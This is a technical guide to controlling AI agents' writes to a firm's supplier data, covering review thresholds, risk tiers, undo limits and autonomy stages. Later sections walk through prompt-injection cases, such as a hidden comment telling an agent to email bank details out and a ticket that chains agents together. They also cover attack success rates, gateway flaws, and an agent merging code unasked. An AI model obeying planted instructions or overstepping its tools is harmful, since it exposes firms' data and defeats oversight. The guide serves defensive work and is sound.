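Requiring approval for one write also delays the other proposals in the queue. If one reviewer can decide 20 proposals an hour, an increase from 16 to 17 submitted an hour raises the mean time to a decision from 15 to 20 minutes. The extra proposal takes 20 minutes itself and delays each of the other 16 by an average of 5 minutes, which adds 100 minutes in total.

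Rough numbers are often good enough. For bank accounts, the threshold would still be $5.60, well above $2, if p were a hundred times smaller. The decision is less certain for contact details, where an error rate above 5.7% would reverse it. The firm should therefore focus on measuring the fields near the threshold.

Small errors also add up. If an agent changes 10,000 contact details, the firm can expect 200 errors. Reviewers catch 70% of these, so they fix 140 for $7,000 in total, and the other 60 stay in the data and cause trouble later.

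This assumes that the errors are independent. If one misread instruction makes all 10,000 changes wrong, the average may stay the same, but the firm faces a 2% chance of a disaster instead of regular small mistakes. Cloudflare's hypothetical agent that closed thousands of tickets is an example, since each closure was trivial on its own.

### What an undo can repair

Reviewing a write after it is committed works only if the firm can reverse it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways actions in outside systems can end up inconsistent even though every tool works correctly. Three of them affect undoing a write.

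**The original action may never have happened.** Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice, loses the connection before getting a reply, and requests a refund to be safe. If the payment never went out, the refund creates a new error. The program that undoes a write must first check whether the write happened, which it can do only if the outside system provides a way to check.

**The firm's other agents may have used the wrong value.** In Trofimov and Novikov's example, one branch of a workflow reserves a room and another sends invitations that name it. Cancelling the reservation doesn't correct the invitations. Likewise, an agent may schedule payments using S-114's new terms before a reviewer restores the old ones. When someone undoes version 13, the gateway can use the access log to list every session that read it.

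**People outside the firm may have reacted.** A supplier may buy materials for an order before the firm withdraws the order. As with emails sent from a branch, the firm can prevent this only by holding the order until someone has checked it.

Therefore, u depends on when the first consequence occurs. If someone records 45 days for S-114 by mistake, the firm may pay late, owe interest and lose a delivery, at a total cost of perhaps $500. The threshold is then $7, and the change should wait for approval. But if the payment program runs only on Fridays and a reviewer reliably checks every change by Thursday, a mistake takes only a few minutes of her time to fix. The firm could then commit the terms at once, as long as no other agent acts on them earlier in the week.

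When a write can't wait for approval, another option is to make it temporary. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the example of a security system that blocks suspicious traffic for a limited time. A gateway could commit an urgent price change for 24 hours, then restore the old price unless a reviewer confirms the new one. Customers who had already bought at a wrong price would keep that price, so the firm also needs to limit how much the agent can change it.

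### Turning the comparison into rules

Nobody can estimate four quantities for every write, so the firm needs rules the gateway can apply by itself. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a sensible order, in which the gateway first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and sends the rest to a person. A write that is listed as permitted by mistake is then still blocked if another rule forbids it.

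**No agent should be allowed to change the controls.** An agent that could change its own permissions, the list of reviewers, the approval rules or the access log could remove every other protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves similar decisions for people, including changes to the limits on what a machine may do alone. An agent may still draft a new rule for a person to enter.

**Reversibility comes before transaction size.** Sadalage and Chandrasekaran compare a $50,000 correction in the firm's internal ledger with a $200 payment to an external account. The correction is safer to automate because the firm can reverse it but can't recover the payment. The formula also gives the correction a lower threshold, $0.42 if fixing the ledger takes $30 of an accountant's time, compared with $2.80 for the payment if the $200 is lost. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran sort actions into those the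 firm can reverse cleanly, those it can reverse at a cost, and those it can't reverse, and they require approval for the last group however well the agent has performed.

**The gateway should check conditions at the moment of the write.** In Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's design, a refund requires an original payment that hasn't been refunded and an amount the user may authorise. A person derives these conditions from the firm's policies in advance, so the agent doesn't interpret policy while acting. When a policy document changes, the system flags the conditions based on it for someone to recheck.

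**The gateway should limit the volume of writes.** In WSO2's example, each agent can make only five calls an hour to a tool that deletes records, even with permission to use it. WSO2's gateway refuses further calls, but one with a review queue could turn them into proposals instead. The firm should count calls by person as well as by agent, since one person can run several agents at once, as Joe did in Cloudflare's example. It should also limit total amounts, because an agent could otherwise make fifty payments of $200. The review queue needs a limit too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer, above which the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

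**A person should review any write that no rule covers.** For example, a new column in the supplier table won't have a rule yet, so agents' writes to it should wait for review until its owner decides otherwise.

A language model could judge such cases instead. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people work alongside web-browsing agents, uses a model to judge whether an action is irreversible or potentially harmful. The model is instructed to require approval when unsure. Sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, but an ordinary web search doesn't. This approach is useful when an agent can click on anything. But hostile text may also influence the judging model, so a gateway should let that model add reviews but not remove them.

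For supplier data, the rules might produce this list:

| Write | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers, approval rules, agents' permissions | forbid |
| Bank account, payment terms, credit limit | review before commit |
| Contact details | review after commit; above 20 an hour, before commit |
| Product category tags | check a 5% sample |
| Marking a reminder as read | log only |
| Any field not listed | review before commit |

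### Cloudflare's four tiers

Cloudflare's WriteGuard assigns each tool to one of four risk tiers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson follow three tools for GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, where pull requests are called "merge requests".

| Tier | Examples | GitLab tool | What WriteGuard does with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read only | search issues, view the status of a build | `get_merge_request` | passes the call through unchanged |
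| Minimal impact | add a reaction, mark a notification as read | none described | |
| Contained write | add a comment, update an issue field | `create_mr_note` | adds a note that an agent wrote the text, runs the tool and logs the call |
| Critical | start a production deployment, delete records in bulk | `merge_mr` | blocks the call and logs the attempt |

In one example, an engineer asks an agent to help review a merge request, and the agent tries to merge it without being asked. Merging at Cloudflare usually starts a deployment, so the company wants a person to do it. WriteGuard stops the merge call before any of the tool's code runs.

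It doesn't queue the merge for approval. An engineer who wants the merge makes it herself in GitLab, where the code, comments and test results are on one page. This works well because GitLab is a review system. A gateway for business data needs a setting between "enabled" and "disabled" that turns the call into a proposal, because a system like a supplier database doesn't have review built in.

The tiers also apply to whole tools. "Update an issue field" may be a contained write for every field of a ticket, but a tool that updates any field of a supplier record can change both the phone number and the bank account, which may belong in different tiers. The firm can split that tool into several or have the gateway check which field each call changes.

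### Why a "read-only" label is no proof

An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or as destructive, meaning that it may delete or overwrite something. Copying the tiers from these labels would save work, but according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the labels are only hints, and an agent's software must not trust them unless it trusts the server. By default, an unlabelled tool counts as one that writes and may destroy data.

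Nothing checks a label against the code, though. A developer may label a tool "read-only" and later add a function that writes, or may mislabel the tool deliberately. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools whose descriptions don't match what they do, and advises checking tools before agents can see them.

Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and found that no one had to approve the call in 60.7% of pairs. If every application prompted the user unless a label marked the tool as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are labeled read-only or non-destructive. The true share is probably higher than 5.4%, because the researchers' software missed many destructive tools. Users would also be interrupted more often. Among tools that had looked destructive but turned out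 not to be, the share of pairs in which the application prompts the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Many tools have no label or one that gives little information. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public servers and found that 26% had no label. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Excluding that publisher, 47.2% had no label. No standard label indicates whether the firm can undo a tool's action.

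The firm should therefore assign the tier itself after reading the code or testing the tool on a copy of the data, and check again when the tool changes. If the firm still misjudges a tool, the database's own permissions block the write.

### Approving an operation once

Some writes follow the same pattern every time, so a reviewer can approve the pattern instead of each call. *Safelist GraphQL Operations for AI Agents*, by Soormally, describes how this works in a product from his employer, WunderGraph. GraphQL is a language for requesting and changing data through a company's programming interfaces. During development, an agent can see the full structure of the data and write any request. The developers save the useful requests as files, and colleagues review each file like other code, checking which fields it touches, whether it exposes personal data and whether it is safe to repeat.

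In production, each approved file becomes one tool. The agent can fill in the declared inputs, such as a supplier number, but can't write a new request. If the structure of the data changes, the software rechecks every file and drops any that no longer fit. Agents can't access a new field until someone approves an operation that uses it.

This limits what kind of change an agent can make, but it doesn't show that a particular value is right. An approved operation called "set payment terms" would accept either 45 or 60 days for S-114. Approving an operation can replace approving each call only if software can check everything that matters. For example, an operation could mark a supplier record as a duplicate if another active record has the same tax number and the duplicate has no open invoices. The database can confirm both conditions, and the firm can remove the mark later.

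Suppose the firm has 1,000 such duplicates. Reviewing each for three minutes takes 50 hours, while carefully reviewing the operation itself might take two hours. But a flaw in the operation affects every call. For example, if two subsidiaries legitimately share a tax number, the operation will mark one of them as a duplicate each time. The firm should therefore start with a low hourly limit and check the first results by hand.

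### From recommending to acting alone

An agent's treatment can change as evidence about it accumulates. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | recommends a change | decide, and make the change themselves |
| Supervised | prepares the change and waits | approve or reject it |
| Autonomous with guardrails | acts within set limits | set the limits and respond to alerts |
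| Full autonomy | carries out all actions | make spot checks |

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a similar ladder but apply it to each skill separately. A sales agent might assess new leads without supervision but only draft contract terms. This suits the purchasing agent, because a good record with phone numbers is weak evidence that it reads contracts well. In their design, only a person can raise a skill's level, while ordinary software can lower it after a serious failure. No agent can write to the field that holds the level. The position paper reports no test results and does not settle what other evidence should raise or lower a skill's level.

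The cost comparison suggests an answer. Review after commit is cheaper when p × c is below w / u, and p × c is the share of proposals that reviewers reject or correct because they are wrong. For contact details, the limit is $2 / $50, or 4%. If reviewers found 14 errors in 1,000 proposals, the true share could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, so the agent can move up. With no errors in n proposals, the plausible maximum is about 3 / n, which gives these requirements:

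| Field | Cost of a caught error (u) | Limit on the share found wrong | Proposals needed with no error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact details | $50 | 4% | 75 |
| Payment terms | $500 | 0.4% | 750 |
| Bank account | $40,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |

Few firms will ever process 60,000 bank account changes, so no realistic track record would justify committing them without human review. This is consistent with the rule that irreversible actions always need approval.

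If promotion depends on few rejections, an agent can seem ready merely because its reviewers approve everything. The firm should first plant errors to confirm that its reviewers catch a good share of mistakes. It should also test the agent before each promotion, as Sadalage and Chandrasekaran advise, by replaying recorded cases with simulated tools so that a failure does no harm. An agent with a new model or prompt can behave differently, so it should start a stage lower until it has passed the same tests.

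After a promotion, reviewers have to check enough writes to notice if the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 writes a day, and a reviewer checks 50 of them and catches 70% of the errors in those 50. If 2% of writes contain errors, she finds three or more errors on about one day in 30. If the rate rises to 10%, she finds that many on about two days in three. If the agent returned to review before commit whenever she found three or more errors in a day, it would usually do so within two days of the rise, with about one false alarm a month at the 2% rate.

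Larsen and Moghaddam suggest judging a pilot mainly by how quickly it reaches full autonomy, checked against how often people have to roll changes back. Making speed the target is risky because whoever runs the pilot will want to give full autonomy to agent skills that should stay supervised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that people keep making some decisions themselves so that they don't lose the ability. For example, the supplier data owner could enter every twentieth change of payment terms directly from the contract and then compare her value with the agent's.

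## Testing against hostile data, mistakes and outages

The review rules are meant for proposals that start with something the buyer wants. But the purchasing agent also reads contracts, emails and notes that suppliers wrote, and anyone who can write to those sources can put instructions in them. Prompt injection occurs when the agent wrongly treats such text as instructions to follow.

### Instructions inside a record

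*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example from purchasing. A user asks an agent to work through a checklist for new suppliers. The file contains a comment, hidden from human readers, that tells the agent to look up suppliers' bank accounts and email them to an outside address. A susceptible agent does so, and the user sees only a completed checklist.

The user's request and the contents of the file reach the model as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, since they could run a user's input as part of a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that programmers solved this by fixing the command's structure before inserting the input. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so nobody has found an equivalent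 fix inside the model.

Hostile text can also come from sources that look internal. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) lists who can write to each source a support agent reads. Employees with edit access can change internal documents, and customers fill in the names, addresses and notes that a database query returns. The governed store has the same weakness. Its quality checks can confirm that S-114's payment terms are a valid number, but they don't make the free text in a delivery note safe for an agent to obey.

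An injection does the most damage when an agent can access private data, read untrusted text and send information out, the combination described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An outsider can then put instructions in the text that make the agent send out the private data. The data can leave by email, but also through a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link that the user clicks.

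Several agents can have this combination between them even if none has it alone. In a test described in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the security researcher Aaron Costello planted an instruction in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a platform for running business processes. The agent that read the ticket called on other agents, which could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow told him the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. When a firm checks for this combination, it therefore has to include the abilities of every agent that the purchasing agent can call.

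The purchasing agent needs both supplier data and contracts, so the firm should remove its ways of sending data out. The agent gets no email tool and no open web access, and its chat window doesn't load outside images. Stevens allows a little more in his support system. A reply without customer data can go out once an employee approves it, but a reply with account data stays a draft for the employee to send.

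### Evidence without authority

Closing the outward channel prevents theft but not harmful writes. To prevent those, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran suggest that retrieved text may inform a proposal but never authorise an action. Suppose someone has written in a contract that changes to S-114's terms need no review. The agent may quote that sentence in its proposal, but the gateway takes its review rules from its own settings, so the proposal still waits for review.

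Narisetty and colleagues relate this separation to Biba integrity, an older security model. A program that reads less trusted data drops to that level of trust and can no longer authorise changes to more trusted data. Only approval through a trusted channel can lift the restriction, and in the gateway that channel is the reviewer's own login.

Progent is a system that checks each tool call against rules outside the model. In one test, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, at 2.6%. The test used one weak model and one attack template, so a more skilled attacker might still get through.

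A forged amendment can still persuade the reviewer, and the hash check won't catch it because the file hasn't changed since the agent filed the proposal. In a similar incident at Meta, with no attacker involved, an employee followed an agent's flawed advice and exposed company data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled".

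To check an important field, the reviewer needs a source that the sender of the evidence can't alter. She can open the signed copy in the contract system or phone the supplier on a number already on file. A number in the letter can't be trusted, because a forger would supply his own.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 AI models through text in emails, files and web pages. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the targeted action and hid the attack from the user in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks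 of this kind because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. According to Anthropic figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance within 15 attempts was 20.0%. In OpenAI's own tests, covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in content succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The AI companies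 reported these results about their own products.

Even a 0.2% success rate is a risk if an outsider can keep trying. If attempts were independent, about 350 emails would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Willison makes the same point about filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. A better model means fewer hostile proposals reach reviewers, but the firm still needs the limits outside the model.

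### Planting a test instruction

Because a successful attack may leave no sign in the agent's reply, the test has to look at tool calls. For S-114, it could work like this:

1. Copy the supplier data and documents to an isolated environment, where simulated tools stand in for email and payments.
2. Add an instruction to one contract, for example to request 90-day terms.
3. Ask the agent an ordinary question that requires the contract, such as what the firm owes for paying late.
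4. Check in the log that the planted text reached the agent.
5. Count the attack as successful only if the agent proposes 90 days.
6. Check that the agent also answered the question.

Steps 4 and 5 matter more than they seem to. Shaw audited an existing test and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts had never reached the agent, yet the test counted all 43 as trials. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required the same tool. Shaw scored the same 258 runs by this method and by checking the content of each call. The attack success rate was 21.7% by the first method and 1.2% by the second. The first method would count a purchasing agent as compromised even if it correctly proposed 45 days.

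Step 6 shows whether a defence also stops legitimate tasks. In Shaw's test of one frontier model, a second model that judged each tool call stopped no additional attacks, but the share of legitimate tasks that didn't finish rose to 11.5%. The firm should save the full record of every run, since Shaw could find these faults only by comparing the test's code with its data.

The firm also has to adapt the planted texts to the defence it is testing. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter blocked every attack in a fixed set, but 28.0% succeeded after software had adapted them to the defence. Attacks worked considerably better when the user's request was vague, so the firm should test requests like "sort out S-114's contract" as well as precise questions. It also needs many trials, because even if none of 43 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%.

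### One supplier's prices in another's offer

An agent can also leak data without reading any hostile text. Sierra's engineers worried that a coding agent would read one customer's internal procedures and copy them into another's to save time. Sierra's production systems keep customers' data separate, but chat channels and internal documents often have no field that shows which customer they concern.

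Sierra's gateway therefore tags each tool response with a customer, if there is one, and a level of sensitivity. Suppose the manufacturing firm used the same method to keep its suppliers' prices apart. The purchasing agent requests a chat thread about an upcoming negotiation, and the gateway examines the response in three passes:

1. Ordinary code lists the suppliers the thread might concern. It finds the number S-114, an email address at S-208, and the word "Summit", which is also a supplier's name.
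2. A fast model narrows the list. It drops Summit because the thread mentions a sales summit.
3. A slower model decides that the thread is about S-114 and contains confidential prices. The S-208 address belonged to someone copied in by mistake.

The first two passes save money and time because the slower model processes only a few candidates. The gateway records that the agent has received sensitive data about S-114 in this session. If the agent then requests S-208's price list, the gateway blocks the call.

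The method adds some wrong tags and misses some correct ones. The *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* acknowledges false positives but gives no rates. Missed tags are more dangerous. If the first pass doesn't recognise a supplier's nickname, for instance, the later passes may never check for that supplier. The firm can test this with documents whose correct tags it already knows, including some with nicknames and some that mention two suppliers. It should count missed tags and false positives separately.

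Some people have a good reason to combine the data, such as a buyer comparing two offers. Sierra lets users approve such access through a deliberate action outside the agent's session, so the agent can't lift the block itself. The approval goes into the audit log. But if only the user has to approve, a buyer who shouldn't see both price lists can still combine them. For suppliers' prices, the firm could require a second person's approval. Scheduled jobs have no user present, so Sierra makes them declare in advance which customers and tools they may access.

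A block within one session also doesn't stop data from passing between sessions. The agent could save S-114's prices in a notes file today and open it tomorrow while working on S-208. The gateway has to tag saved notes too, and a test should cover this case.

Sierra avoids some of the problem by withholding the raw data from the calling agent. When someone wanted to study how its customers use "journeys", the workflows that their agents follow, Sierra built a tool that returns only a summary for one customer at a time, rather than every journey in full. A separate model first rephrases the question to make sure that it is harmless and doesn't ask for sensitive details.

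The purchasing agent could use such a tool to learn which kinds of clauses are common in supply contracts. Its summaries can still reveal too much, so the firm should put a unique invented phrase in a test contract and check whether any summary repeats it. The answer can cite the contract and version behind a summary, but only people allowed to read that contract should be able to open it.

### When an approved fact is wrong

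Suppose the reviewer approves 45 days for S-114 on the basis of an amendment that belongs to another supplier. Version 13 is now the official record. Every answer about S-114 cites it correctly and passes every check against its source. Later, an agent proposes 45 days for S-114's sister company and cites version 13 as evidence. The second reviewer sees an approved record from the governed store, which she has less reason to doubt than a supplier's email.

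A simple model shows how far this can go. Let k be the number of later proposals that rely on one wrong fact and are wrong as a result, and c the share of them that reviewers catch. Each error then leads to k × (1 − c) further approved errors. As long as that number is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is:

```
total errors = 1 / (1 − k × (1 − c))
```

If each approved error leads to two more wrong proposals and reviewers catch 75% of them, one error becomes two on average, counting the original. If it leads to four, each error produces another approved error on average, and the total grows without limit until someone intervenes. Reviewers may also catch fewer of these errors, because the evidence looks official.

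The firm can lower k by requiring original evidence for every change. A proposal may cite version 13 to show S-114's current terms, but a change for the sister company must cite the sister company's own contract.

Past decisions are still useful as examples, for instance of how reviewers have interpreted an ambiguous clause. Akhtar and Freeman control what enters their library of precedents with a "promotion gate", which comes after the commit and records who promoted each decision. For payment terms, a second person could promote a decision after the supplier has accepted a payment on the new terms.

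A decision that is correct in one case can be a bad precedent for another. In Akhtar and Freeman's invented product series, the sensor label DISCH-T means mixed air on one type of unit and supply air on another. A precedent therefore needs a stated scope, such as "contracts under the 2025 framework agreement".

Demoting a wrong precedent, which flags the decisions that relied on it, is only the first step in the repair. For version 13, the firm would correct S-114 and then trace the consequences:

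| What used version 13 | How the gateway finds it | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sister company's new terms | the evidence field of the proposal | a reviewer checks its own contract |
| The January cash forecast | lineage records | software recalculates it |
| An agent's answer to a buyer | the access log | the gateway notifies the buyer |
| A late payment to S-114 | the link from the payment to the record | finance contacts the supplier |

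The gateway shouldn't reverse all of these automatically, because the sister company may really have 45-day terms. It should also trace anything that relied on the sister company's record.

Akhtar and Freeman propose studying how far a wrong precedent spreads before someone demotes it, but they haven't built the gate or measured its effects. A firm can run this study on a copy of its data by planting a wrong value, letting agents work with it, then correcting it and comparing the gateway's list of affected records with the records that changed. Any changed record missing from the list shows where an agent used a fact without citing it.

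### When the gateway itself fails

A fault in a gateway's own software can let a harmful request through. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes several such flaws in an open-source gateway, all since fixed. In one, a rule for blocking certain text checked only the first part of a long request, but the gateway forwarded all of it. In another, the gateway applied one system's permissions to a call but sent the call to a more sensitive system.

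Since the first fix, a rule fails to give a result when a request is too long to inspect. If it is a "deny" rule, that failure doesn't block the request. Guan notes that the documentation recommends "allow" or "require" rules where a failure must block the request. The firm should test this by making each rule fail, for example with an oversized request or by switching off the service that supplies permissions, and confirming that no write goes through.

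When the gateway stops working altogether, the firm can respond in three ways:

| Response | What still works | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse everything | work that people do without agents | staff look for another way to give agents access |
| Reads only | answers from a read-only copy | the copy is out of date |
| Emergency route | urgent changes by a named person | nobody reviews a mistake before it takes effect |

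Refusing all requests, including reads, is the right first response to a suspected break-in, because an attacker who controls the gateway could return false payment terms with convincing citations. The firm should also revoke the gateway's own credentials, because an attacker who has copied them could still use them after the agents are switched off.

Read-only mode suits a simpler failure, such as a broken review page. A firm with central switches for write tools, like those Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe, can turn off all writes quickly. If the gateway itself is down, agents need a separate read service with the same permission checks, and each answer should state how old the copy of the data is.

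The emergency route is for changes that can't wait, such as blocking payments to an account that turns out to be fraudulent. A named person logs in with a credential that expires after a few hours, and a second person checks every change the next working day. The database has to give the record a new version number each time. Otherwise, if someone changes S-114 directly and it stays at version 12, an older proposal will pass the version check and may overwrite the emergency change.

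### The restore drill

A backup is useful only if the firm can restore it, which a trial restore can show before an outage. If Lemkin had tested a rollback beforehand, he would have known that Replit's agent was wrong about it.

The drill should take place in an environment that can't reach email or payment systems, and someone who didn't build the gateway should follow the written instructions. The main steps are:

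1. Restore the data, proposals, approvals and review rules from the same moment. If the proposals are older than the data, the gateway may treat a committed change as still waiting.
2. Ask for S-114's terms and open the citation. Then open a citation from an older answer, to confirm that the earlier versions survived.
3. Recover the changes made after the backup from a log stored elsewhere. If the backup ran at 02:00 and a reviewer approved 45 days at 15:14, the restored record will still give 30.
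4. Resend a proposal that the gateway committed after the backup. It should return the earlier decision and not apply the change again. For a payment, a failure here could send the money twice.
5. Compare permissions with the current staff list. An old backup can give a former employee back the right to approve proposals.
6. Record how long the restoration took and which changes were lost.

The firm should then restart the agents gradually, because they may all resend their failed requests at once and flood the review queue.

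### Five measures to watch

- **Calls outside the gateway.** Compare the logs of the data systems with the gateway's log. In a case described in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an employee whose assistant couldn't read internal documents through MCP gave it a separate access token, and it got in. To confirm that the comparison works, make a harmless direct call now and then and see whether it turns up.
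- **Unsupported citations.** Check a sample of answers each week and report the share of citations that don't support their claims. Report stored values separately from contract passages.
- **Planted errors caught.** Report the share for each type of field, together with the number planted.
- **Age of the oldest proposal.** An average can look healthy while one difficult contract waits for three weeks.
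- **Reversals after commit.** Count the approved changes that someone later had to undo, and how long each error lasted. A fall in this number is good news only if people are still checking committed data as often as before.
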